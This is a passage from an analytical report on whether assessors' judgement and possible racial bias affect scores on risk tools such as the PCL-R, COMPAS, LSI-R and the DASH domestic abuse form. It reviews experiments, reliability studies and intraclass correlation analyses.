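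The officers then read two short accounts of a hypothetical adolescent accused of shoplifting or assaulting a peer. The accounts didn't mention race and left the causes of the behaviour ambiguous. Officers who had seen the race-related words rated the adolescent's character more negatively, thought him more to blame and more likely to reoffend, and favoured harsher punishment. Their stated attitudes towards Black people made no difference to the size of the effect.

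Because the cue was assigned at random, the experiment provides a kind of causal evidence that the Washington findings lack. The cue changed both the officers' view of the youth's character and their estimate of risk. But the experiment does not directly show bias in real assessments. The accounts gave no race, so nobody compared judgments of Black and white adolescents, and an assessor in an interview normally sees the person's face.

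The effect may also be fragile. In *Does Unconscious Racial Bias Affect Trial Judges?* (2009), Rachlinski, Johnson and colleagues used Graham and Lowery's method on 133 American judges. Each judge saw 60 words for about 0.15 seconds each, then read about a 13-year-old shoplifter and a 16-year-old armed robber and rated how likely each was to reoffend on a seven-point scale.

| Judges' average rating (1 to 7) | Race-related words (63 judges) | Neutral words (70 judges) |
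|---|---|---|
| Shoplifter will commit a similar crime | 2.58 | 2.36 |
| Shoplifter will commit a worse crime | 2.23 | 1.94 |
| Robber will commit a similar crime | 3.54 | 3.61 |
| Robber will commit a worse crime | 3.17 | 3.48 |

Judges exposed to the race-related words gave the shoplifter slightly higher ratings and the robber slightly lower ones, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Rachlinski and colleagues also gave the judges an Implicit Association Test. Judges who more readily associated white faces with good words recommended somewhat harsher sentences after the race-related words. This result was only marginally significant, and the corresponding relationship for ratings of reoffending was not significant.

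This replication is disappointing, but it does not refute the original result. With 63 judges in one group and 70 in the other, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average) and a much smaller chance of detecting a modest one. Judges may differ from officers, and their cases were less ambiguous because the robber confessed and said that his friends had dared him, which supplies an external cause. Psychologists have also failed to reproduce several well-known priming effects since Graham and Lowery published. Their result is a good reason to run better experiments, but a poor basis for claims about real risk scores.

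### One case, three backgrounds

A more direct method is to give assessors the same case, change only the person's background, and have them score it with a real tool. Australian researchers did this with postgraduate psychology students, randomly assigning each one an account of a young offender who was South Sudanese, Indigenous or Anglo-Australian. The students scored him on a short screening version of the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, a widely used tool for young offenders, and described their perceptions of him. The researchers found no evidence of cultural bias in the scores or the perceptions.

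This result deserves more weight than the priming studies on the narrow question of whether a named background changes the boxes people tick. Whether it rules out a modest bias depends on the number of students. The usual rule for comparing two equal groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is:

students needed per version ≈ 16 ÷ d²

where d is the true difference in standard deviations. The table applies the rule and adds what each difference would do in practice, on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve and that the cut-off labels 30% of the comparison group high risk.

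| True difference (d) | Students needed per version | Share of the other group labelled high risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 400 | 37% |
| 0.5 | about 64 | 49% |
| 0.85 | about 22 | 63% |

A difference of 0.2 is small by the conventions of psychology, but it would put seven more people in every hundred into the high-risk category. The researchers would have needed about 1,200 students to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size between any two of the three backgrounds. Experiments on postgraduate psychologists rarely have close to that many participants, so the null result is much better evidence against a large bias than against a modest one.

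The method also leaves out most of an assessor's discretion. In a written account, the questions, the youth's replies and whether to believe him are already settled, so the students only had to interpret and code the facts. Students are also recently trained and have no caseload, which could make them more careful than a probation officer working to deadlines.

People who notice what an experiment is about may also adjust their answers. Rachlinski and colleagues gave their judges a third case, a fight between two basketball players, and this time stated the defendant's race. White judges were about equally willing to convict a Black defendant (33 of 45) and a white one (35 of 44). Black judges convicted the Black defendant less often (9 of 18) than the white one (24 of 26). Most of the judges said they had suspected a study of racial bias, although the mention of race was their only clue.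 The researchers think the white judges were motivated to compensate. If the word "Indigenous" had the same effect on the Australian students, the experiment measured how they score when they are trying to avoid bias.

That may be less of a flaw than it sounds, because a real assessor can also see the person being assessed and knows that discrimination is wrong. The difference is that nobody is obviously checking the real assessor, and an officer completing one report among hundreds has little reason to stop and ask whether they would have ticked the same box for a white boy.

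*Unconscious bias in students of health professions* (2025) reports a similar result from a larger experiment in a related field. The researchers showed 416 students a set of invented patients, whom three quarters of the students rated "realistic" or "rather realistic". They varied the patients' gender, age, social position, migration background, sexual orientation and type of illness, and found no consistent bias in what the students expected of them. The few significant effects were small. But the students' answers clustered at the favourable end of the scales, which leaves little room for differences to appear. The students were also judging how willing they were to help someone and how cooperative that person would be, and judging whether somebody is dangerous may bring out different stereotypes.

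### Experts who thought a side had hired them

The strongest experiment on how context affects a score tested the influence of the side an assessor works for, not race. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues published it in 2013, and Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes their method. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two scoring tools, in return for scoring some case files later at $100 each. About three weeks after the training, 108 experts came back and spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. All of them then scored the same three sex offenders from real past cases, and some scored a fourth. Only four experts guessed that the legal case was invented.

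One tool was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which measures psychopathic traits and is often used by American courts when they consider how dangerous someone is. An assessor normally reviews the records and interviews the person, then scores 20 items as 0, 1 or 2. Many of the items concern personality and emotion, much like the remorse and attitude items on youth tools. The other tool, the Static-99, is more structured and leaves less to judgement.

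On each of the three main files, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average. The effect reached 0.85 standard deviations in the largest comparison. It was weaker for the Static-99, as one would expect if context affects scores through the assessor's discretion. The experts' experience, specialty and attitudes to sex offenders did not explain the differences.

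The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, to imitate a trial. In 29% of pairings, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that ordinary variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairings, but that figure is probably too low. The tool's manual puts the standard error of a single score at no more than three points. If both scores have an error of that size, the standard error of their difference is 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, and a gap of more than six points in a given direction would occur in about 8% of pairings. The observed 29% is still far higher. Because the experts were in effect assigned to sides at random, the lawyer's story is the only good explanation for the average difference.

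Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the experts their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to this kind of bias. Public employees named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced experts. As Murrie put it, "everybody thought it was somebody who was unlike them." These answers suggest that most of the experts did not notice the effect on themselves. However, people may also deny a bias they are aware of, and a paid consultant has an obvious reason to please the client. *Empirical Test of Adversarial Allegiance* (2024) still describes the mechanism as unclear.

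The experiment shows that trained people can score identical files differently because of something that has no bearing on the answers, even when they use a fixed form. It is sometimes also used as evidence that racial bias must affect scores in the same way, but loyalty to a client and prejudice against a group are different motives. Professional norms forbid both, yet an expert is more likely to be watching for racial bias after years of public argument about it. The size of one effect is therefore weak evidence for the size of the other.

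### Reliability outside the laboratory

Murrie's team had first noticed the problem in real trials. They reviewed all 43 trials that Texas had held since 2000 on whether to confine a sex offender after his sentence, and found 23 in which experts for both sides had reported a PCL-R score. The state's experts gave an average score of 25.9, and the offenders' experts gave an average of 18.0. In eight cases, only the state's expert scored the man at or above 30, the usual cut-off for calling somebody a psychopath. In no case did only the offender's expert do so.

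The average gap of almost eight points in court is more than twice the gap in the experiment. Some of the difference may come from lawyers choosing their witnesses. Defence lawyers could ask several experts for a first opinion before hiring one, and in 19 other trials only the state's expert gave a score. The two experts also interviewed the man separately, often months apart, so they worked from different answers, while everyone in the experiment read the same file.

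Agreement between the opposing experts in Texas was poor, with an intraclass correlation of 0.39 when scores are grouped by case. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 23 cases, and the 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to 0.72. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* compares this with figures of 0.86 to 0.94 from research studies, where raters train together and researchers retrain or replace those who disagree. In Belgium, where different raters scored the same people in prison and then in hospital, the figure was 0.42. Those raters were not hired by opposing sides, so that cannot explain their low agreement.

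Agreement is not always low. *Predicting Institutional Violence*, a study of prisoners in Mexico, cites field reliability results that range from 0.45 to 0.92. Reliability depends on the assessors and their working conditions, so the figure in a tool's manual, which was measured on other assessors, may not hold for an agency's own staff.

Differences between evaluators accounted for about 32% of the variation in total PCL-R scores among 558 sex offenders assessed in Texas, according to Palo Alto University. That is nearly twice the 17% that Myhill and colleagues found for British police officers. The differences remained after researchers controlled for offenders' self-reported antisocial traits, which makes differences in the cases a less likely explanation.

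Training may reduce disagreement between evaluators. Scores differed less among the 11 evaluators who said they had attended a PCL-R workshop than among all 14, though the group is too small to show that the workshop was the reason. But making scores more consistent, for example by banning interviews, could also make them less predictive. In another comparison that Palo Alto University reports, licensed clinicians who interviewed people varied more in their scores than graduate students who read only the files, but the clinicians' scores predicted later violence better. An interview lets an assessor notice both relevant and irrelevant things.

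### How little direct evidence there is

Venner and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-cultural reliability and rater bias in forensic risk assessment*, reviewed research on whether assessors' cultural bias affects risk scores. They found little work on the question itself, so they drew on related research, including studies of agreement between assessors, their loyalty to the side that hires them, overrides and training, and concluded that the process "may be vulnerable" to bias. That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on analogy, and the Australian vignette experiment, which tested the question directly, did not support it.

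Statisticians can also look for the problem in existing records by testing whether each item on a tool relates to the underlying trait in the same way in every group, a property called measurement invariance. If two people are equally antisocial but assessors are quicker to tick "lacks remorse" for one group, that item will stand out. *Psychometric Properties of a Risk Tool Across Indigenous Māori and European Samples* lists the few such comparisons of Indigenous and white people, most of which were done in Canada with the PCL-R or related tools. Some found that the items worked the same way in both groups. Another, which used a different method, found that Indigenous and white youths differed in how likely they were to be marked for certain items on two parts of the tool.

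A tool can pass this test even if its scores reflect prejudice. If assessors score one group more harshly on every item by roughly the same amount, no item stands out, and the analysis will attribute the higher scores to a higher level of the trait. The test is good at finding a stereotype that affects one item, such as remorse, but it often misses a general suspicion of a group.

Experiments with working professionals have tended to focus on decisions made after the risk score is calculated. In *What's risk got to do with it*, researchers presented judges and probation officers with hypothetical youths who differed in race and risk level, and asked about confining them. That design can detect bias in how people use a finished score, but not in the answers that produced it.

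A closer test would let the assessor conduct the interview. Mental health researchers already use standardised clients, people who play a client and give every professional the same replies. *An Ecological Model for High-Risk Professional Decision-Making in Mental Health* reports that professionals reach very different conclusions even then. Researchers could give Black and white actors the same script, have probation officers interview them and complete a real tool, and record which questions each officer asked and which replies led the officer to tick an item. If each officer saw actors from both groups, the large differences between harsh and lenient officers would not affect the comparison, and the study would need fewer people. But an officer who meets two similar boys of different races in one afternoon may guess the purpose as quickly as the judges did, so researchers would have to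 spread the interviews out and mix in other cases.

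## Interview questionnaires in American criminal courts: COMPAS and the LSI-R

Two of the best-known American scoring tools, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) and the LSI-R (Level of Service Inventory–Revised), are commercial products that combine court records with the defendant's answers in an interview. The LSI-R leaves the assessor much more to decide than COMPAS does.

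### How assessors fill them in

Tim Brennan, a psychometrician, and Dave Wells, a corrections professional, developed COMPAS in the mid-1990s. The company equivant, formerly called Northpointe, licenses it. *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?* (Karp, 2023) describes a 2011 version with 137 tick-box questions. Some answers, such as past arrests, come from records. The defendant supplies others, including how many of his friends have been arrested and how far he agrees with a list of opinions. A few are the assessor's own judgments, such as whether the defendant is a suspected gang member. In Michigan, a probation agent completes the tool while interviewing the defendant for the report that the judge reads before sentencing (Michigan Department of Corrections, *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report*, 2017).

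COMPAS produces risk scales, which predict reoffending, and need scales, which guide treatment. The formula is secret, but Karp infers from the company's guides that the risk scales probably leave out the defendant's attitudes and friends. Michigan's manual lists mostly criminal history and past failures on supervision as inputs to these scales, plus drug use, education and employment. The assessor's judgement therefore has less influence on the risk scores than one would expect from the long questionnaire. It can still influence courts through the need scales. Karp found Wisconsin judges and lawyers treating high need scores as predictions of crime, although the company's guide says these scales "are not meant to be predictive".

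Donald Andrews, a criminologist, and James Bonta, a psychologist, created the LSI-R for Canadian probationers. It has 54 items in ten areas, including criminal history, companions and attitudes, and each item can add one point to the risk score. The assessor reads the file and then holds a semi-structured interview, built around open-ended questions. The interview takes 30 to 45 minutes, according to MHS's *LSI-R*, the publisher's page for the tool. Afterwards the assessor, not the interviewee, scores every item. Austin's *How Much Risk Can We Take?* reports that 37 items need a yes or no and the other 17 need a rating on a four-point scale.

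Agencies disclose little about these tools, so it is hard to tell exactly which courts use them in 2026. Karp pieced together a list from court opinions, briefs and published reports. As of 2023, judges had recently considered COMPAS scores at sentencing in Wisconsin, California and Michigan, and LSI-R scores in Alabama, Illinois, Kansas and Oklahoma. These states are the most likely to use them now, though any of them may have switched since. Ohio, Indiana and Texas use versions of another interview-based tool, the Ohio Risk Assessment System. MHS still sells the LSI-R but recommends its successor, the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory.

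### One answer, two codes

An interviewer can score the LSI-R item "Any prior convictions?" from the file alone. If the file shows a conviction, the person gets a point regardless of who does the scoring.

Answers to opinion items are less certain. *Interview Questions*, an interview sheet from Livingston County, New York, contains items that match COMPAS, including "A hungry person has a right to steal." The four answers run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Suppose a defendant replies, "If his kids were starving, I wouldn't blame him." One assessor might tick "agree". Another might point out that not blaming a thief is different from giving him a right to steal, read out the options again, and get "disagree". If the defendant fills in this part on paper, the assessor doesn't make this choice.

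The gang item leaves more to the assessor's judgment, because the assessor must record suspected as well as admitted gang membership. If a man says "I grew up with those guys, I still see them at my cousin's," one assessor might conclude that he belongs to a gang, while another might conclude only that he visits his cousin.

Attitude items on the LSI-R need the most interpretation. EPIC (2019), a privacy group, obtained Idaho's scoring guide through a records request. On the item about whether an offender is "unfavorable toward convention", a 3 is for someone committed to society's institutions, and a 2 is for someone "supportive of a relatively pro-social lifestyle". Karp reasonably objects that it is hard to see any difference between the two, but choosing between them doesn't affect the risk score. Under the key in the Idaho Department of Correction's *Idaho LSI-R Scoring Guide*, only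 a 0 or a 1 adds a risk point, while a 2 and a 3 differ only in how many "protective" points they earn.

A rating of 1 adds a risk point, but a 2 does not. Suppose a man says of his warehouse job, "It pays the rent, but the rules are a joke." An assessor can give him a 2 for being in steady work or a 1 for showing contempt for rules. The guide also gives unprompted remarks and behaviour during the interview as much weight as answers to direct questions, so a bored or sullen manner may also affect the rating.

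A single point seldom changes a person's category. But Pennsylvania's medium band ran from 16 to 22, so eight doubtful points could move someone from the top of the low band into the high band. Under Idaho's guide, a result is valid with up to five items left blank, so an assessor who is unsure about an item can leave it blank for one person and score it against the next.

### What the ProPublica dispute left untested

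In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had ignored the groups' different rates of reoffending, and that the scores predicted equally well for both. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel reanalysed the data and also found no racial bias by the usual standards for testing. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) and Chouldechova (2017) then proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot both be calibrated and have equal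 error rates across them. Both sides' main figures could therefore be right, and their disagreement was about which kind of equality a fair score should have.

ProPublica and Northpointe both compared finished scores with later arrests, but nobody checked whether assessors had recorded the same reply in the same way for Black and white defendants. Biased recording can leave calibration almost intact, as the invented example with groups A and B showed, so Northpointe's defence could not rule out input bias. The gap in error rates that ProPublica found could not establish it either, because a real difference in reoffending would produce the same kind of gap. To test for input bias, researchers would have needed recordings of the interviews or a second assessor to repeat them.

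The published reliability figures for COMPAS don't show whether different assessors would score the same defendant alike. Michigan's manual reports a coefficient of 0.80 for the "criminal attitudes" scale in a sample of 47,679 offenders. This measures internal consistency, or whether people who score high on one item also score high on the others. An assessor who disliked a defendant and marked him harshly on every item would raise the figure. The manual also reports correlations of about 0.8 between repeated tests, which show stability over time. Van der Knaap, Leenarts and colleagues (2012) noted in *Reevaluating inter-rater reliability in offender risk assessment* that research on agreement between COMPAS assessors appeared to be lacking. The scales in Northpointe's field guide (2011) include a "lie scale" to check on the defendant, but it doesn't detect an assessor who distorts the answers.

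In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS at sentencing, with warnings about its limits. The court reasoned in part that a defendant could check the listed questions and answers for accuracy. This check can catch a wrongly copied conviction, but it works badly for the gang item, because a defendant who denies being in a gang can hardly prove that the assessor did not suspect him.

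### How often LSI-R assessors agree

Researchers have tested agreement between raters on the LSI-R more thoroughly. When Austin and others evaluated the instrument, Pennsylvania's parole board was using its scores to help decide whom to release. Two staff members independently scored the same prisoners within two weeks of each other, and 118 of the 120 cases in the sample received both scores.

| First assessor's rating | Second: low | Second: medium | Second: high |
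|---|---|---|---|
| Low (5 prisoners) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Medium (28 prisoners) | 3 | 14 | 11 |
| High (85 prisoners) | 1 | 17 | 67 |

The two assessors chose different risk levels for 34 prisoners, or 29%. The 71% agreement overstates their consistency, because most of the prisoners were rated high. Two people assigning ratings at random in these proportions would have agreed about 55% of the time. The medium rating was the least stable. The second assessor repeated it for only half of the 28 prisoners the first had rated medium.

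Fewer than 20 of the 54 items reached 80% agreement, and Austin thinks an agency should delete any item below that level. Assessors agreed 96% of the time on whether a prisoner had any prior convictions and 86% on whether he was employed. Karp reports that agreement was 72% on "unfavorable toward convention" and 63% on "supportive of crime". Part of this gap arises because nearly all prisoners have prior convictions, and two assessors who always ticked "yes" would agree perfectly. But the items with acceptable agreement were mostly factual, as one would expect if the disagreement came mainly from judgement.

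The official abstract of *Reliability and Validity Study of the LSI-R Risk Assessment Instrument, Final Report* (Austin, Coleman and colleagues, 2003) describes the tool's reliability in these prisons as "problematic" and reports that only 8 of the 54 items were associated with recidivism. A short version built from those items put 188 people in the high-risk group, and 69% of them failed on parole, compared with 58% of the 522 people the full LSI-R put there. The sample was not representative of everyone released. The most common failure was breaking a parole rule, and parole officers have discretion over whether to report those breaches, so the outcome also depended on their judgement.

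Rocque and Plummer-Beale's later study, *In the eye of the beholder?* (2014), tested the LSI-R in another correctional agency. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Why Inter-Rater Reliability Matters for Recidivism Risk Assessment* gives the result as an intraclass correlation of 0.65, grouped by case. This is "good" by one common rule of thumb, but Duwe and Rocque, who studied how disagreement affects prediction in Minnesota, would call anything below 0.75 poor.

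An ICC of 0.65 is easier to judge in points. Suppose total scores in an agency have a standard deviation of 8, an invented but plausible value. The gap between two assessors' scores for the same person would then have a standard deviation of 8 × √(2 × 0.35), or about 6.7 points. On average, the two scores would differ by about five points, which is most of the width of Pennsylvania's medium band.

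Training is the usual remedy, but Austin reports no second test after retraining, so the Pennsylvania work can't show how much it would have helped. *Assessing the Inter-rater Agreement of the Level of Service Inventory Revised* (Lowenkamp, Holsinger and colleagues, 2004) reports the best result. It tested 167 practitioners at the end of a three-day course and found agreement above 90% even on attitudes and companions. Karp accuses the researchers of having "stacked the decks", because everybody scored the same printed description of an offender. The researchers acknowledged that a true test would need each assessor to gather the information separately. Their study shows that trained people can code the same written information in the same way, at least soon after the course, but it didn't test whether two assessors would get the same information from interviewing the same person.

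The Dutch study by van der Knaap and colleagues did require separate interviews. It tested RISc, a Dutch tool modelled on a British one. Assessors take a four-day course, and a full assessment takes four to five hours. The researchers randomly paired 38 probation officers and had both members of each pair interview the same offenders, 75 in all, about a month apart on average. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on the overall risk categories was at least 0.61. By my calculation, the Pennsylvania ratings would score about 0.57 on the same measure, so the Dutch officers may have done only slightly better, even with far more time. Agreement was only "fair" on many of the items about thinking and attitudes. The officers also knew that a colleague would repeat their work, which probably made them more careful than usual.

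Disagreement between assessors does not show which one is wrong, so *An Examination of the Inter-Rater Reliability and Rater Accuracy* compares ratings on the LSI-R's successor with scores set by expert trainers. Four trained students rated nine recorded interviews and were less consistent and less accurate on attitudes and companions than on education and employment. Four raters is a very small sample, but they all heard the same recordings, so differences in questioning cannot explain the errors.

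The published results described here show that assessors differ, most of all on items that call for interpretation. They do not compare disagreement about Black and white offenders, so they cannot establish whether prejudice explains any of the differences, though it could.

### Answers that follow the decision

Reliability studies also assume that assessors are trying to get the answers right. Miller and Maloney (2013) questioned that assumption in *Practitioner Compliance With Risk/Needs Assessment Tools*, using a national survey of frontline community corrections staff. They distinguished completing a tool from complying with its purpose. An officer may fill in every item carelessly, or may adjust the answers until the score supports a decision the officer has already made.

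The second habit is deciding on the risk level first and then choosing answers to match. Suppose a probation officer decides within five minutes that a man needs close supervision. If his LSI-R total is 21 and high risk starts at 23, the officer needs two more points, and the attitude items are the easiest place to find them. The LSI-R's simple scoring, which helps defendants check their results, also makes this manipulation easier. It is harder with COMPAS because the officer doesn't know how many points an answer is worth.

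When an officer adjusts the answers to justify an early decision, whatever led to that decision affects the score, whether it was a sensible observation, a full caseload or the person's race. A later reader sees a total that seems to support the officer's view independently, although the officer produced both. The adjustment is deliberate, but unconscious prejudice could have shaped the decision.

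The survey relies on officers' accounts of their own work, and some officers will be reluctant to admit manipulating a form. General questions about an officer's habits also cannot show whether they adjust answers more often for one racial group. *Probation and Parole Officers' Compliance With Case Management Tools* cites Miller and Maloney for the claim that unsystematic use "can create disparate" outcomes, but these outcomes need not differ by race.

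The problem is probably more common in some agencies than in others. A research review summarised in Palo Alto University's *The link between risk assessment and management* found that professionals do not consistently follow risk assessment tools, but that the tools seem to help more with managing risk where agencies introduce them carefully and train staff. A supervisor could catch careless answers by comparing completed forms with recorded interviews, but would find it much harder to catch a point added to an attitude item, since the officer can usually defend it.

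### O'Neil's objection to the questions

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician, used the LSI-R as one of her main examples in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). She objects to questions about a prisoner's background, such as when he was first involved with the police and whether his friends or relatives have criminal records. Someone from a poor, heavily policed neighbourhood will have more to report than someone from a comfortable suburb who behaved the same way. She adds that a judge would not let a prosecutor raise a brother's convictions at trial, yet they count toward the score. She also fears a feedback loop, in which a high score leads to a longer sentence, the sentence makes it harder to find work, and the resulting crime seems to confirm the score.

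Most of this concerns the tool's design. Even if every assessor recorded every answer perfectly, people whose relatives had convictions would still get extra points. The tool's builders chose those items, and the courts chose to use the total at sentencing. O'Neil says the prisoner fills out the form, but leaves out the person who scores it.

The same items also cause a problem at intake. An LSI-R assessor must decide whether a man has "some criminal acquaintances", and most people know somebody who has broken the law. An assessor who probes harder when a man comes from a particular neighbourhood will find more such acquaintances. Removing the items would solve both problems, whereas better interviewing would solve only the one at intake.

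Racial gaps in scores for attitudes towards authority can also come from either the tool's design or biased input. Karp cites a 2019 Pew survey in which 44% of Black respondents and 9% of white respondents said that the police had unfairly stopped them. If a tool gives points for distrusting the police, its design will produce a racial gap even when everyone answers honestly. Input bias enters if two men make the same complaint and the assessor records the white man's as a bad experience and the Black man's as hostility. The Washington probation reports, in which officers more often blamed Black youths' character, make this a reasonable worry.

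Scores alone rarely show whether bias came from the questions or the assessors. Karp cites a meta-analysis of the LSI-R family of tools, which found that nonwhite people scored higher in most areas, including attitudes, but that their scores predicted reoffending less well. Questions that penalise disadvantage could produce this pattern, and so could assessors who add unwarranted points.

### Whether structure leaves less room for prejudice

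Defenders of these tools reply that judgement without them is worse, because an official can then rely on anything, give it any weight, and never write it down. In-Mind's *Risk assessment tools and criminal reoffending* illustrates this with the case of Thomas, a Dutch man sentenced in 1993 for an arson that injured nobody. Professionals kept him in a secure hospital based only on their opinion, although a structured tool would probably have rated him low risk. Michigan's manual cites a meta-analysis covering 56 years of research as evidence that statistical tools predict behaviour better than professional judgement does.

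The reply is persuasive about prediction and about factual items. An officer who must enter the number of prior convictions has little chance to exaggerate a person's record, and two officers will almost always enter the same number. The reply is much weaker for items such as "supportive of crime", where the assessor makes the same judgement of character as an officer writing a prose report and turns it into a number. Karp suspects that the number makes matters worse, because a judge who would be alert to slanted wording in a report may trust a score. Training evidently helps people apply the rules to a written case, but there is much less evidence that it makes them conduct interviews in the same way.

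A fair test of the defenders' claim would be to have officers assess the same people with and without a tool and compare the racial gaps. The evidence on accuracy and reliability cannot replace this test, because a method can predict better overall and still be harsher on one group.

The attitude items also contribute little to prediction. A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Karp reports an AUC of 0.57 for the COMPAS "criminal thinking" scale in two large studies and for the LSI-R's attitude section in Hawaii. An agency that adopted a structured questionnaire to limit prejudice would have good reason to drop these items first.

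## Police questions to domestic abuse victims in England and Wales

When somebody reports domestic abuse in England and Wales, the officer who attends usually fills in a risk form with the victim. In most forces the form is DASH, short for Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour-Based Violence. The officer asks 27 questions, ticks "yes" or "no" for each, adds notes, and grades the victim's risk as standard, medium or high. Unlike COMPAS or the LSI-R, DASH has no official formula, and the officer is supposed to judge the risk using the answers as a guide.

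Chief officers adopted DASH in 2009 so that every force would assess risk in the same way. An expert panel based it on two older checklists, which drew on studies of domestic homicides. Myhill and colleagues found no published evaluation of the finished form and no detailed account of how the panel tested the questions.

In practice, many people count the "yes" answers. SafeLives, a charity that helped develop DASH, recommends that agencies other than the police refer a victim for extra help if she has 14 or more. Some police forces use the same threshold, although their own guidance says that DASH has no cut-off scores. Myhill and colleagues found no published evidence for the number 14, and they met officers who were reluctant to grade a case as high risk without enough "yes" answers. If a woman has 15 true "yes" answers and the officer records two of them as "no", her count drops to 13,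 below the threshold. The officer can still use professional judgement to grade her as high risk, but that safeguard depends on the same person who recorded her answers incorrectly.

### What a high-risk grade brings

A high-risk grade sends the case to a multi-agency risk assessment conference, or MARAC, where several services agree on a plan for the victim. *Criminal Charges, Risk Assessment, and Violent Recidivism in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Black, Grogger and colleagues, 2023) lists the support she may get, including safety planning, secure or new housing, health care and help with restraining orders. About 40% of victims receive help with housing. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Routes to Safety Technical Report*, MARACs discussed 128,434 cases in the year to March 2025, and the police had referred 63.5% of them.

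Lower grades bring much less help. In fieldwork by Myhill and colleagues, one victim who was very frightened and wanted support was graded medium, though an officer thought she should have been graded high. The support service turned her down because it had funding only for high-risk victims. The College of Policing notes that some forces pass a case to specialist officers only if it reaches a certain level of risk, so a low grade may go unchecked.

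It is less clear that the extra help prevents violence. In Greater Manchester, officers graded just under 9% of 154,102 incidents between current or former heterosexual partners as high risk. Black and colleagues compared these cases with similar cases that had lower grades, and looked for a further report of violence with injury or a sexual offence within a year. The high-risk grade had no discernible effect. Pressing charges against the abuser cut such reports by about five percentage points, from an average of 13%.

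A wrongly recorded "no" may still do harm. The estimate covers only victims whom officers graded as high risk, and those they missed might have benefited more. Housing or health care can also help a victim even if the violence doesn't fall. And the comparison is fair only if officers had no unrecorded reason to think the high-risk victims were in greater danger.

### How much the answers depend on the officer

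To measure the officer's influence, Myhill and colleagues obtained all 118,512 DASH forms that about 3,000 officers in one English force completed between March 2018 and April 2021. For each of the 27 questions they fitted a separate random-intercept logistic model:

logit(Pr(yᵢⱼ = 1 | uⱼ)) = β₀ + uⱼ, where uⱼ ~ N(0, σ²)

Here yᵢⱼ is 1 if officer j ticked "yes" on form i, and 0 otherwise. The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which lets the model add effects together without producing a probability below 0 or above 1. β₀ is the log-odds of a "yes" for an officer in the middle of the range, and uⱼ is how far officer j is above or below that. The model assumes these amounts follow a bell curve with variance σ², estimated from the forms. In this model, the chance of a "yes" depends on which officer filled in the form. The model contains no facts about the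 incident, so it treats all differences between one officer's forms as leftover variation.

The intraclass correlation, grouped by officer, compares the two kinds of variation. For a logistic model the usual formula is:

ICC = σ² ÷ (σ² + π²/3)

π²/3, about 3.29, is the standard value for the residual variance on the logit scale. The table gives results for five questions. Its last two columns, calculated from the ICC, show how often an officer one standard deviation below or above the middle would tick "yes". About one officer in six falls beyond each of these points.

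| Question | "Yes" on all forms | ICC | Officer one SD below | Officer one SD above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury in the current incident | 13.9% | 0.07 | 8% | 20% |
| Control or excessive jealousy | 20.1% | 0.17 | 8% | 32% |
| Strangling, choking or similar | 8.8% | 0.20 | 3% | 15% |
| Sexual abuse | 4.3% | 0.29 | 0.8% | 7% |
| Abuser has hurt anyone else | 11.0% | 0.32 | 2% | 20% |

Forms averaged 4.4 "yes" answers, and the ICC for this total was 0.17, as noted earlier. The ICC for each of the 27 questions was more than twice the top of the 1.5% to 3.2% range typical of survey interviewers. The lowest was for the question about current injury.

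Officer effects are smallest for questions about injuries, a pregnancy or recent baby, and disputes over contact with children, which are easy to see or to say. They are largest for questions that are awkward to ask or risky to answer. The figure of 0.27 for whether the abuser has been in trouble with the police is surprisingly high, since the force often holds that information itself. Perhaps some officers check the records and others rely on what the victim knows.

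Officer effects tended to be larger for questions later in the form (a correlation of 0.41). Some officers may hurry or stop early, or some victims may lose patience with them. It is impossible to tell from the data, because a spoken "no" was not distinguished from a refusal or a question that the officer never asked.

### How much could come from the cases

Myhill and colleagues interpret the intraclass correlation (ICC) as variation due to the officer rather than the abuse. This interpretation is too strong because incidents were not randomly assigned to officers, so the ICC also includes any differences between their caseloads.

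Two facts suggest that differences in the cases explain only part of the effect. First, Black and colleagues report that dispatchers typically send any available unit nearby, so which officer attends which incident may be fairly haphazard within one district and shift. Second, if some officers attended much worse incidents, we would expect their injury rates to differ widely too, but the ICC for injury is only 0.07. Differences in the cases could still matter more for other questions, for example if certain officers often deal with long-running abuse that leaves no fresh injury.

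The force also supplied no way to identify victims who appeared more than once. This gap is serious because an earlier study found that over 40% of the domestic abuse incidents police attended involved the same victim and offender. Myhill and colleagues say their estimates are conservative because leaving out this repetition can lead a model to understate variation between officers. But the uneven allocation of cases, which their argument doesn't address, could make the estimates too high. The force's 17% is best read as a large officer effect of uncertain size.

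### What observers saw officers do

The roughly 580 hours of observation help to explain how such an effect could arise. They come from three projects in six forces between 2012 and 2020. The forms for the statistical study came from a seventh force, whose officers were not observed. The same problems recurred across the six forces and over the years, so they probably occurred in the seventh as well.

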